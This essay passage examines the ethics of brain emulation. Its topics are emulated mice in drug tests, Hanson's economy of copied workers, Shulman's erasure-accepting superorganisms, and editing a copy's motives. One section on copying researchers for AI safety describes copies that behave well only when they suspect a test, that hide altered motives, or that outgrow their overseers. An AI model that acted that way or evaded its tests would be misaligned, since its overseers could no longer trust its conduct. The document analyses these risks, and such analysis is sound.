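Because the principle ties a copy's treatment to the original's, it also carries over the gaps in the rules for animals. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* reports his prediction that researchers will start with animals such as pond snails and fruit flies, and even strict laboratory rules place few limits on experiments with invertebrates. Mice can fall through the gaps too. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that the US Animal Welfare Act leaves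 out rats and mice, the species that researchers use most. (Laboratories with federal health funding must follow a separate policy that covers all vertebrates.)

### The rules of the animal laboratory

British rules are stricter. According to *The Interests of Digital Minds*, every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives) needs a licence, and every application requires an assessment of harms and benefits. Researchers must also follow three principles that William Russell and Rex Burch published in 1959. In *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals*, Savulescu summarises these as replacing sentient animals with other models where possible, reducing the number of animals to what the statistics require, and refining techniques so that the animals suffer less.

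If Sandberg is right, an emulation is an incomplete replacement for a laboratory mouse, because the copy might be as sentient as the mouse. So before emulating a whole mouse, a researcher should check whether a smaller model would do. A model of the paw's nerves and part of the spinal cord might be enough to show whether the drug blocks the signal.

Emulation could greatly reduce the number of subjects. Living mice differ from one another, and a researcher needs enough of them to tell the drug's effect apart from those differences. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of mice in each group is

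n ≈ 16 (σ/d)²

where σ is the spread between individual mice and d is the size of the drug's effect. If the effect is half as large as the spread, each group needs 64 mice. With an emulation, the researcher can save the copy's state, run it with the drug, then go back to the saved state and run it without. Both runs use the same mouse, so the spread between individuals drops out of the comparison, and a handful of runs could show what the drug does to that mouse. Learning about mice in general would still take copies of many mice.

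But when a run costs almost nothing, a laboratory might also be tempted to try every dose of a thousand drugs. Any limit on numbers would have to count runs as well as scanned animals. It should probably also count how long each run lasts for the copy, because a fast enough computer could put the copy through a week of pain in a minute.

As for refinement, Sandberg told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers might be far better than real ones, because a programmer could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. That would work well in a study of brain surgery, where pain is only a by-product, but it would ruin the painkiller test, because the copy would have no pain in its paw for the drug to relieve.

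In the painkiller test, the best refinement is probably to keep each run short. Software could monitor the copy's brain activity and stop the run as soon as the paw moves or the pain signal passes a set limit. The copy presumably feels nothing while the program is stopped, because nothing is happening in it. But restarting it would continue from the same moment, with the paw still burning, so the researcher should go back to a state saved before the injection. This removes the copy's memory of the pain, but the copy was still in pain during the earlier run.

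Deleting the copy after an experiment may matter less than making it suffer. Laboratories routinely kill mice at the end of experiments, and the rules that allow this would allow deletion. It is also unclear whether an animal has died if an identical copy of it still exists.

### Faulty copies

Anyone who tunes a mouse brain emulation by trial and error will run many inaccurate versions before reaching an accurate one. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds a human emulation called Emma from the averaged scans of thousands of people. At first her processing is so incoherent that she hardly has beliefs or desires. The company adjusts her by trial and error, and after the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mental life resembles a dream or psychosis. She needs roughly another million years to think coherently.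 Bradley and Saad don't present this as a forecast, and a copy of one mouse should start out more coherent than an average of thousands of people.

A faulty emulation of a mouse might suffer in ways that no living mouse can. A living mouse's brain releases opioids in response to pain, its neurons tire, and the animal may pass out. An emulation could lack all of these limits. It might also be unable to show its distress. Researchers judge a mouse's pain partly from its face, using a scale that covers narrowed eyes, a bulging nose and cheeks, and the position of the ears and whiskers. A copy without a simulated face can't make these expressions, and one with a fault in its motor circuits might lie still while in severe pain.

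Sandberg's principle doesn't fit such copies well. Under it, researchers assume that a copy has the mental properties the original could have, which leaves out any that a mouse could not have. His example of evidence against suffering is also unreliable here. Activity unlike a real mouse's might mean that the copy feels nothing, but a copy in some abnormal kind of distress would have abnormal activity too. He seems to recognise the problem, as he told Ars Technica that the counterpart of an epileptic seizure would probably rule out consciousness but was closer to something worrisome, and that software might experience something even worse than suffering.

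The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia have proposed six principles for animal research. One limits how much an animal may suffer, however valuable the results, with rare exceptions. If a copy were faulty, nobody would know whether an experiment on it had stayed below the limit. Koene (2025), of the Carboncopies Foundation, raises the related problem that choosing the best model means discarding all the imperfect ones.

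### Stricter and looser views

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious experience in artificial systems or knowingly risks doing so. He argues that nobody can calculate the risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies beyond biology. He thinks it is unethical to take such a risk when the harm could be enormous and irreversible, since conscious machines might one day outnumber people. He would let the ban end early, or continue after 2050, depending on what research into suffering finds.

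As a start on that research, Metzinger lists four conditions that he thinks any suffering requires. The system must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the pain as its own. The experience must be unpleasant. Finally, the system must be unable to recognise the experience as merely a representation. If he is right, blocking any one of these would prevent suffering. Engineers might therefore try to emulate a mouse without its model of itself, but nobody knows which circuits to leave out or whether the emulation would still be useful. Metzinger also admits that artificial suffering might first arise in the research needed to prevent it.

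Bradley and Saad would also delay systems like Emma until the ethical problems are solved. The two philosophers had earlier proposed a way to proceed safely, which they call Access, Monitor, Prevent.

1. Access: build an advanced digital mind only if a series of small replacements could, in principle, turn a normal human into it without changing how the whole system functions. They rely on Chalmers's switch argument to conclude that such a mind would feel much as the human does.
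2. Monitor: watch for the internal states that accompany suffering in humans.
3. Prevent: keep the system out of those states.

They think this favours emulation over other ways of building digital minds, since most of the others would fail at step 1. But a mouse fails too, because nobody can turn a human into a mouse without changing how the system functions. Starting from a living mouse instead would link the copy's feelings to the mouse's, but researchers know less about what a mouse feels than what a human feels, because a mouse can't tell them. Faulty copies would fail either version. Another practical difficulty is that researchers would have to show that a copy passes before they built it.

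Step 3 permits something like Sandberg's virtual painkiller, because engineers may shield the copy from painful signals. The basic version of the proposal does not let them delete the brain's pain circuits, since the altered copy would no longer match a normal human. The proposal also rules out the painkiller test, because the test requires a subject in pain.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, doubts that there is a hidden fact about whether a program suffers. Biologists can know everything about how a virus works and still have to decide whether to call it alive. In the same way, he thinks, people could know everything a program does and still have to decide whether to count some of it as suffering. That decision partly expresses what they care about. One person might care about any system that learns to avoid punishment, and another only about systems that have a model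 of themselves. Tomasik gives even very simple learning programs some moral weight, though extremely little.

An obvious objection to Tomasik's view is that whether a mouse is in agony doesn't depend on what anyone decides to care about. The view also seems to excuse a laboratory that decides not to care. Tomasik can reply that people who care about living mice usually have reasons, such as the way pain takes over the animal's behaviour, and that most of these reasons apply equally to an accurate copy.

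Many people would say that present models are too crude to matter, and Sandberg partly agrees. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he recalls switching off his computer and realising that he was deleting a neural network. He decided that it was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he was squashing as he walked. But he has worried about CyberChild, a simulated infant that cried to get milk. It had only 21 neurons in each brain region, but its many connected regions made it more like a whole organism than some much larger networks. He also warns that once researchers have decided that their models do not matter, they will have reasons not to change their minds, including the paperwork they avoid.

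### Three mouse models

Suppose a laboratory scans one mouse and builds three models in turn. The simplest has the mouse's wiring but gives every neuron the same basic properties, as the 2024 fly model did. The next adds working neuromodulators and learning. The last is a full emulation with a simulated body.

| View | Wiring and identical neurons | With neuromodulators and learning | Full mouse |
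|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming the most | Ordinary use is acceptable, because its activity is unlike a mouse's | Treat it as a mouse unless there is good evidence against | Treat it as a mouse |
| Moratorium until 2050 | Allowed, if nobody sees a real risk of consciousness | Probably banned | Banned |
| Access, Monitor, Prevent | Probably too simple for the rules to apply | Do not build it | Do not build it; if the rules accept mice, no pain tests |
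| Tomasik's view | Very little concern for each run | More concern, because it learns from punishment | Probably about as much as for a living mouse |
| Too crude to matter | No protection | Depends on how well it works | No longer applies |

The 2026 fly demonstrations fit the simplest model, which gives little cause for worry. The middle model is the hard case. Its pain could last, because learning would let one bad experience change what it does later. It could also have a fault that makes its distress hard to recognise. Waiting for a convincing mouse emulation before applying any rules would leave this model unprotected until researchers fixed it.

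### Sparing living animals

An ethics committee may reject the emulated test because the copy might feel pain. If the laboratory then goes back to injecting the paws of living mice, which are almost certainly able to suffer, the committee has probably made things worse.

Sandberg's principle doesn't require the committee to do that. It requires treating a copy the same as the living animal, so a laboratory may run any test on a copied mouse that it may run on a living one, under the same conditions. The laboratory would lose only the freedom to run the copy as often as it liked without asking anyone. The objection is stronger against Metzinger's ban, and against Saad and Bradley's strategy if regulators enforced it strictly.

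An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a series of painkiller tests would use 1,000 living mice, each of which suffers one unit. The alternative is to develop an emulation, which takes 200 living mice, and then run it 5,000 times. (As Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* reports, Sandberg himself noted that accurate virtual animals will probably require experiments on living ones.) If p is the probability that the copy suffers as much as a mouse, the expected suffering is

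200 + 5,000p

The emulation is better if p is below 16 percent. The table takes p as 10 percent and then changes one assumption at a time.

| Case (all numbers invented) | Expected units of suffering |
|---|---|
| Living mice only | 1,000 |
| Emulation | 700 |
| Emulation, with shorter runs that remove 80 percent of the copy's pain | 300 |
| Emulation, with a 50 percent chance of having to repeat the tests on living mice | 1,200 |
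| Emulation, with a 1 percent chance that an unnoticed fault makes every run 1,000 times worse | About 5,700 |
| The same fault, but someone notices it after 50 runs | About 750 |

The small chance of a terrible fault outweighs everything else, so a laboratory should begin with a few short runs and check carefully for signs of trouble, though this helps only if someone can recognise them.

The chance of having to repeat the tests also matters a lot. Kugele, in *Virtually Impossible*, doubts that software agents will resemble humans closely enough to stand in for them in research. An emulated mouse is more likely to resemble a mouse closely enough, since it is a copy of one. But a closer resemblance makes it both more useful in the painkiller test and more likely to be in pain. The 200 mice, though, are needed only once. If the emulation served ten such series of tests, each series would account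 for 20 of them, and its expected total would fall from 700 to 520.

Metzinger would reject the calculation because he thinks nobody can put a number on p. Tomasik could keep the arithmetic but treat p as the weight someone chooses to give the copy's pain compared with a mouse's.

### Rules so far

Formal ethics rules for this kind of research protect living subjects. The British licensing system covers "living vertebrates", which presumably excludes software. The ethics approval that Stanford's Digital Brain Project needs is for the people in its scanners. Zanichelli and colleagues set seven requirements for a minimal brain emulation, none of which concerns the emulation's welfare.

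*Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's summary of Sandberg's paper, repeats his call for computational modellers to guard against software suffering. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) recommends using insect emulations as an early chance to write guidelines, before anyone emulates a human.

Chomanski doubts that extending the existing system would be enough. He cites a lack of good evidence that research review boards protect their subjects, and complaints that officials don't properly enforce the US animal welfare law. He would rather give people a selfish reason to look after emulations. A copied mouse could not earn money to pay for protection, as a copied human might, so he suggests letting outsiders sue on its behalf and keep some of the damages. He acknowledges that this would give them a financial interest in finding abused mice, and therefore in mice being abused.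 He thinks companies that insured laboratories against such lawsuits might help limit this problem.

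## Copies made to work: which people and which motives would be selected

A copied human could earn money, so firms would have a reason to make copies and to choose carefully whom they scan. Robin Hanson has studied since the 1990s what kind of person they would choose.

### How a few people could become nearly everyone

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines a contract lawyer who has become an emulation. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with little except her skills. She agrees because she thinks the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, even after repaying a loan for its own hardware. She agrees to more copies for the same reason. They all compete for the same legal work, so the pay falls to the least that any such lawyer will accept. By then most of the other lawyers have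 lost their jobs, and a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of her.

Gizmodo gives Hanson's formula for the resulting wage. If h is the cost of a copy's hardware, T the cost of training one worker for a job, and n the number of copies that share the training, each copy has to earn

h + T/n

If the training cost a million dollars and a million copies shared the cost, each would have to earn one dollar more. Talent would bring no extra pay either, because the most skilled copies could be as plentiful as any others, according to an excerpt from his book published on Econlib.

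Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, applies this reasoning to a whole economy. ("Em" is his word for an emulation.) He expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people, though in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) he said most copies would come from "the best few hundred humans".

An invented example shows how quickly this could change what people are like. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would gladly work very long hours for a bare living. A company scans 10,000 people at random, including one with this trait, and the emulations then multiply in rounds. In each round, the number with the trait grows r times as fast as the number without it. After n rounds, the ratio of copies with the trait to copies without it is

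rⁿ / 9,999

| Advantage in each round (r) | Rounds until half have the trait | Rounds until 99 percent have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 97 | 145 |
| 2 | 14 | 20 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 |

With a twofold advantage, the trait would become nearly universal in 20 rounds. Twenty human generations take about 500 years. Hanson expects an economy of copies to double about once a month, and if each round took a month, the change would take less than two years. The change could also happen at once, because investors would probably look for suitable people before paying for any scans.

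Copying also passes on everything else in the brain. Having children shuffles people's traits, so a useful trait can spread without the others that accompanied it. If the chess player were the best coach available and her gambling didn't affect her coaching, a million copies of her would want to gamble at night. Rare traits that employers ignored would mostly vanish. Among 300 originals, the chance that anyone has a particular one-in-10,000 trait is about 3 percent. But if one of them had it, and each original had the same number of copies, the trait would become about 33 times as common as it is now.

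Hanson thinks selection would also act on how much people want to make copies of themselves. Those who disliked the idea would fall behind in number, while those who loved having copies would multiply for a while and then run short of money. He expects that in the long run most copies will want whatever brings their line of copies the highest financial return.

### The working life Hanson expects

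In Hanson's scenario, copies work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it. Most are near the most productive age for their job, often 50 or older. He predicts, from research on productive workers today, that they would tend to be clever, conscientious, agreeable, calm, married, religious and early to rise.

Short-lived duplicates called "spurs" do most of the work. A spur starts out rested, does a task that may take an hour, and then ends or retires. This cuts costs by a factor of two or three, because spurs need little rest, but nobody benefits later from what a spur learns. In *The Age of Em*, a talk with the same title as his book, Hanson describes a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for 20 years. In fact he split into 1,000 copies each day, each copy did a two-hour job, and one of them went on to the next day. Together the copies worked 2,000 hours a day,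 and the one that continued had perhaps 14 waking hours off, so more than 99 percent of their waking time went into plumbing.

Hanson thinks most copies would be glad to exist, because they would live in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger, dirt or disease and would come from people who like to work. He adds that productive people tend to be happier. But firms would select for output, so they would favor happy people only to the extent that happiness and output are correlated. Hanson also says copies need never feel pain, but a firm might well copy a brilliant accountant whose brain produced pain by itself.

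He expects the copies to stay recognisably human because brains are too complicated to redesign. In his scenario, engineers can run, stop or erase a copy, change its speed, and make a limited set of small adjustments. (Whether anyone could build a copy while understanding so little is disputed.) He therefore thinks copies might lose some of their interest in sex, art or parenthood, but are unlikely to lose any major human capacity. He expects the most lasting features to be those people need for dealing with one another and those they share with most other mammals.

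Parental love may be the value least suited to copies made for work. Hanson calls the wish for children perhaps the hardest value to change in a copy, and children would be a poor investment when a firm could make a trained adult at once. A copy of the chess player would love her daughter as much as she does, but a thousand copies could not all raise the girl. Employers would probably prefer originals who could bear that separation or who had no such attachment.

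### Copies that accept being erased

Hanson compares the end of a spur to the end of a party for a guest who has taken a drug that will make her forget it. She could believe she is about to die, or merely that she will forget the evening. He predicts copies will take the second view because it helps them get along in a competitive world, though he does not claim it is philosophically correct. The reviewer in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* expects more conflict, since every spur would be fully aware and have its own identity, but concedes it would have little time to plan an escape.

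Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members accept erasure for the sake of a shared aim. He calls such a group a superorganism, and thinks it would have three large advantages:

1. It could save a worker's state at her most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.
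2. It could teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the ones that learned best and delete the rest.
3. It could put copies through staged situations to find out what they were loyal to, then use new copies from the same saved state and delete each one before experience changed its values.

A copy that cared mainly about its own survival would try to avoid all three.

Shulman thinks some people already have suitable attitudes. Some soldiers, for example, are willing to die for their country. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought she dies. A spur's position is harder than that traveller's, though, because nobody will remember its last hour.

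Such attitudes might be harmless in ordinary work such as plumbing but dangerous in a government. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a first strike, but only by losing 90 percent of its own population. Ordinary people would each face a 90 percent chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies, so it might attack. It could also staff a police force with millions of copies of one loyal officer and restore them to their saved state before any had time to develop doubts. Shulman notes that such a force could protect a liberal constitution as easily as a tyranny.

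Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that property, contracts and trade could provide most of these gains more cheaply. People could agree to the terms of a copy's life, including how it would end, before the copy was made. He thinks shared values are expensive to maintain, because copies that learn different jobs grow apart and it may be impossible to merge what they have learned. He expects some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, but much less than it would take to produce total devotion to a group.

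His reply is convincing about devotion. But a spur under contract could still change its mind ten minutes before the end, and the contract is easier to enforce if the spur doesn't resist. Both accounts therefore imply that employers would favour people who don't much mind ending, but only Shulman's implies that they would favour people who would die for the group.

### What competition might remove

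Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, expects selection to go much further. In a review (Econlib, 2016), he asked why firms would not simply copy the most "robot-like" people, who work constantly, never complain and have little private life. He added that employers could put a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives to find out how much they could achieve, then use the results against all the other copies (Econlib, 2016). In another post, he argued that docile workers would also be cheaper because owners would not have to spend anything on frightening them (Econlib, 2016).

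In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson responds that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine and physical labour, and that nobody gets the best out of a few hundred brilliant people by torturing them. He also points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked about 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850 and were still recognisably like people today. On the first point, Caplan replies that free workers who are hurt can quit, and that even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution.

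To measure how much they disagreed, Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged about 80 percent of the claims wrong. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside a few claims that he thought Caplan had misread or not judged, which lowered the figure to 63 percent. Half of the remaining disagreements came from Caplan's view that copies would be like robots, and excluding those lowered it to 31 percent. Hanson said he had found no research showing that robot-like people are the most productive in modern jobs, and asked Caplan for some.

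Employers would face a trade-off between docility and talent, because even ten billion people are too few to supply every combination of rare traits. Suppose one person in 10,000 is as docile as Caplan describes, and docility is unrelated to talent. Then a million people are that docile, and the most talented of them is about one in a million. An employer who ignored docility could choose the most talented of all ten billion. If talent follows a bell curve, those two people are about 4.8 and 6.4 standard deviations above average. The docile one might be the better choice for drafting standard contracts, but probably not for inventing things, so Caplan could be right about some jobs and Hanson about others.

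The psychiatrist Scott Alexander worries more about what firms would do to the copies after choosing them. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he points out that engineers could imitate a stimulant's effect in one part of the brain, with no body to damage, and reload a saved copy if anything went wrong. A high dose of an existing antidepressant can already suppress sexual desire. Employers might also control the brain's reward centre directly to decide what felt good to a worker. Alexander thinks copies treated this way would never think, or want to think, about anything except the task. He sees little difference between this world and one where machines trade with other machines and nobody benefits.

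Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that most human habits exist because they were useful. He argued that breaks make even well-motivated people more productive, that a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities a focused one would miss, and that workers who neglect their colleagues often lose out to those who don't. His example was Alexander, who has a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time. He said firms would want many copies of Alexander "pretty much just as he is".

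This is a good reply for workers with careers, but not for spurs, because a copy that exists for an hour has no use for friends or a hobby. Its employer could give it a simulated stimulant as soon as it started and delete the copy before the side effects mattered. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work, so most working hours could be as narrow as Alexander fears, even if longer-lived copies kept their friends and days off.

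According to Shulman, Nick Bostrom, co-author of the Oxford roadmap, warned in 2004 that competition could largely eliminate happiness, humour and conscious experience. *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises his later version of the argument, in which an advanced civilisation might have nobody in it to benefit if conscious experience is not the most effective way to earn wages. When a reader on Econlib suggested keeping a copy's intellect and removing its self-awareness, Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part one could cut out to do this and "leave the rest working fine".

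An employer would see only the copy's work, so could not select directly for or against conscious experience. Cost-cutting is probably the greater risk to that experience. A reader of Overcoming Bias argued that a copy that did the same work with 10 percent less processing power could take over an industry. After many such cuts, an emulation might no longer have the original brain's organisation, and Chalmers's argument that a copy would feel what the original feels applies only while that organisation stays the same.

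### Copying someone trustworthy

Some AI safety researchers have considered copying people for a different reason. They want advanced AI to act on human values, but nobody can write those values down completely. A decent person already has them in working form, so a faithful copy of her brain should have them too, without anyone needing to define them. Many copies of a careful researcher could then work on making AI safe, or engineers could gradually improve one copy until it was itself the advanced AI. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, considers emulation as a step of this kind, though not as a stable place to stop. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.)

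The plan depends on a scan capturing a person's values as well as her memories, which is plausible but untested. Even a perfect copy would have ordinary human failings. *3. Uploading* argues that a properly aligned AI would have no self-interested desires and would want to survive only to keep helping others, which is more selfless than even very good parents are.

That is a much higher standard than people apply to one another. Patients trust surgeons who also care about money, partly because other people can stop a bad surgeon. A copied researcher who worked under similar supervision could be useful without being morally perfect. The objection becomes serious if the copy grows more capable than the people who would need to stop it.

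The copy would also live in conditions that no human has experienced. At a thousand times human speed, it would experience about 83 years in a month of outside time, and it would spend much of that time among other copies of the same researcher. People who had known the researcher for decades would have seen how she behaved with friends, a boss and limited power, but they could not know how her copy would behave after a century outside those conditions.

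Supervisors could restart a copy from a saved state every few days, as Shulman suggests, but each new copy would have to learn from notes what the last one had discovered. They could also test copies, and Hanson expects copies to agree to occasional tests in simulations they can't tell from reality. Copies that met an unusual temptation would then suspect a test and behave well. This could deter misconduct for as long as they had doubts, but their good behaviour would reveal little about what they would do if they were sure the situation was real.

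Copies of one person are also bad at checking one another's work. If a researcher has a 20 percent chance of missing a flaw in a design, three independent researchers with the same ability would all miss it less than 1 percent of the time, but three copies of her might all miss it nearly 20 percent of the time, because they share her blind spots.

An imperfect copy could be worse than the original in ways that are hard to see. Hanson suggested in 1994 that models with faults in details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Engineers would notice that, but they might miss a smaller fault that left the researcher's knowledge intact and weakened her restraint, as the brain tumour did to the schoolteacher and dopamine drugs do to some Parkinson's patients. Nobody knows whether restraint would usually fail before ability. But engineers can test ability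 in an afternoon with hard problems, whereas restraint matters most in rare situations, such as when a person believes that nobody can stop her, so they would tend to keep some dangerous copies even after discarding the incompetent ones.

### Changing what a copy wants

Bostrom discusses a partial remedy in *Superintelligence*. Engineers could adjust a copy's motivation with the digital equivalent of drugs, even without fully understanding how the brain produces motives. They could try each change on a few copies, let unaltered copies inspect the results, and restore the earlier state if something went wrong. He leaves open whether the adjustments could be precise enough to keep a copy safe as it became far more intelligent than any human, and notes that the experiments would raise ethical problems.

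Dopamine drugs give some reason for doubt, because their effects vary so much between patients. Trials on copies of the same person would avoid that variation, and engineers could run far more trials than any hospital could. However, a change in values might not show for months or years, and a copy with altered motives might have reasons to hide them.

Steven Byrnes is more worried about what other people would do with the same knowledge. For safety, he would like a copy of a clever and kind adult to be a file that runs perfectly but nobody understands, so that almost any change would break it. Its owners could run many copies but not turn them into anything else. He doubts anyone could make such a file, because he thinks researchers will have to reverse engineer the brain before they can emulate it.

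Once they had done so, they could separate the parts of the brain that learn from the circuits that supply its inborn drives. Byrnes gives the example of someone who trains a new brain model with ten times as much cortex and replaces all its drives, including hunger, sympathy and the wish for companionship, with a single drive to maximise a company's share price. The model would learn as a human does but have no reason to develop human values. He thinks that if researchers published their methods, such altered minds would follow the first emulations within a couple of years.

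This undermines the argument that a copied brain comes with human values. An unaltered copy might have them, but the knowledge Byrnes thinks is needed to make one would also let others build minds without them. His example also goes beyond Hanson's economy, where employers have to choose from the motives existing people have.

In their 2014 paper *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg concluded that the wider risks depend a lot on the order in which the technologies arrive. If emulation came early, while computers were still slow, its effects would be more gradual. They also thought, less confidently, that it might be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them, which fits with Byrnes's preference for a file that nobody can modify. Computer security was another major factor in their analysis. If owners can protect their processors, emulation looks comparatively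 safe. If thieves can easily take over other people's machines, they could run many stolen copies, and copies of trustworthy researchers would be attractive targets.

### Whether copies could arrive in time

Both scenarios assume that human emulations come before AI that can do the same work. Hanson used to ask experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come in 20 years, and they typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At that rate, human-level AI would take two to four centuries. AI has advanced much faster since then, while a human emulation is still decades away, according to the forecast the Allen Institute reported.

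Very capable AI could speed up the neuroscience, but parts of the work would remain slow. Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature before researchers can measure how they change with experience. A cautious team would test the whole method on mice before destroying a human brain to scan it. Preparing and imaging the human brain would take months more, even with thousands of microscopes. A year from the arrival of such AI to the first human copy would be quick, and the decisions the copied researcher was meant to help with might have to be made sooner.

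The copy would also be expensive. Suppose it needs 20,000 of the graphics processors that AI companies used in the mid-2020s, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At $2 an hour for each processor, it would cost $40,000 an hour to run. If it could run at five times human speed, the work a person does in an hour would cost $8,000, compared with perhaps $200 for a living expert. Better chips and simpler models would lower the price, but they would make other AI cheaper too.

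Hanson's thousandfold speed looks unachievable on hardware like this. A detailed model updates its neurons about every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At a thousand times human speed, every processor would have to finish its update and exchange results with the others within 0.1 microseconds, and light travels only 30 metres in that time.

If other AI is already cheaper and better at most jobs, few firms will pay for copied lawyers, and the selection that Hanson describes will hardly begin. Some people might still pay to copy themselves, a relative or someone they admire, but they would not be choosing them for their devotion to work.

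An emulation of the trusted researcher would be more likely to be ready in time if governments agreed to stop developing more capable AI for some years. But living researchers could spend those years working on the problem for $200 an hour, without having their brains sliced.

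## The scanned person, the copy and the owner: who may decide what is copied

A 52-year-old translator has had bouts of depression since her twenties and drinks a bottle of wine most nights. She agrees to let a company scan her brain, a process that will destroy it, and run the copy as a translator. The company proposes to remove the depression and the craving for alcohol before the copy first runs, so that the copy never feels either. Suppose it can do this, although treatments for living patients are far less precise.

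She views the two edits differently. She has tried to stop drinking four times and would be glad to lose the craving. She hates being depressed too, but she thinks it has made her a patient friend and a good translator of sad novels, and she isn't sure how much of her patience or skill would survive without the depression.

### The original, before the scan

The translator has experienced both conditions, and she is the only person who can refuse the scan. Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, offers a general argument for letting her decide. He starts from the rights to life and to seek happiness, which mean little unless people are free to act and control their own bodies. Since a person's happiness may depend on changing her body, she has a right to change it, and since thinking is part of the body, the right extends to her brain. In his view, others may not force a change on her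 or prevent one, but they don't have to help her make it.

One of his examples is a health official who wants to save money by curing everyone with a disability. Many people would welcome a cure, but others have made the disability part of who they are and would feel attacked. The company has a similar motive to remove depression from a copy, because a copy that is never depressed will miss fewer deadlines.

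Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults. He sets aside mental illness, "pre-persons" and deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems, and the translator's case involves all three. He says that hard cases don't refute a general principle. That is fair, but his principle then offers little guidance on her case.

The scanned person's freedom to change herself covers the copy only if the copy is her. If she survives as the copy, she is arranging her own treatment, like a patient who agrees to surgery before the anaesthetic. If the copy is someone else, she is more like a parent choosing a child's traits, although the copy will wake up aged 52 with her memories.

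Medicine has a similar dispute. In 1993 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a woman with dementia who seemed happy. He argued that if she had signed a document while still well, refusing treatment for any later life-threatening illness, doctors should obey it. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should care for the contented patient she is now. A copy would have a stronger claim to be heard than this patient, because it could understand the decision and argue about it.

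Depression complicates the translator's consent as well. Most people with depression can make medical decisions, but in a bad month she might agree to any edit, or to the scan itself, because she doesn't much care what happens to her. Sandberg told Live Science that destroying the original brain would be equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. A sensible safeguard would be to ask her several times over a year, when she is sober, including during some good months. If she always wants to lose the craving but wavers about the depression, her consent supports removing only the craving.

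### The copy, afterwards

The copy has the strongest claim to decide in one respect, since it has to live with the result. The company could run an unedited copy for an hour, explain both edits and ask whether it wants them. But the copy would spend that hour depressed, wanting a drink and learning that its old body was gone, which is what the company hoped to avoid. The company would also have to accept a refusal.

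Whoever edits the copy could instead run it and offer to reverse the changes. But the edit itself may make the copy approve of them. People who recover from depression are usually glad too, and nobody holds that against their treatment. However, a psychiatrist can't directly set a patient's opinion of them, whereas someone editing a brain model might make the copy pleased about everything, including the edit.

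Asking both versions would help in some cases.

| | Edited copy approves | Edited copy objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited copy wanted the edit | Good evidence for the edit | The edit probably went wrong |
| Unedited copy refused | Unclear, because the edit may have caused the approval | Good evidence against the edit |

The craving probably belongs in the top left, because the translator already wanted to lose it. The depression could easily end up in the bottom left. A depressed copy might refuse the edit out of hopelessness, and a cheerful copy might approve it just because it is cheerful, so neither answer would settle the matter. The comparison also leaves two copies, and somebody has to decide what happens to the unedited one.

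### Minds designed to be content

An editor who can lift the copy's mood might also be able to make it love working without pay. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) ask in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* whether it is wrong to create a mind that is happy to serve. One of their examples, borrowed from Douglas Adams, is a talking cow that wants restaurant guests to eat it. Another is Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile.

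The philosopher Steve Petersen defends creating willing servants. He argues that servants who enjoy their work aren't suffering, and that they have chosen it freely if they would still choose it after careful thought. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that the cow and the butler lack self-respect, because they have the same moral status as the people they serve but treat their own lives as worth less than a meal or a smile. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame the designers for this.

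Self-respect doesn't explain every case. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to dive into the sun, collecting scientific data and feeling ecstatic as it dies. Its mission is worth something, so the probe isn't obviously undervaluing itself. They compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other careers and then freely chooses the same mission. The two probes may end up with identical values, but only Second Probe had the chance to form different ones. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that designers should give any mind with a humanlike ability to reflect on its values enough time and experience to change them.

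An unedited copy of the translator would do well by this standard, because she spent 52 years forming her values. Removing the craving would leave those values intact and might make them easier to act on. Adding a love of unpaid work would make the copy more like Robo-Jeeves, with memories of a life that had given her different values.

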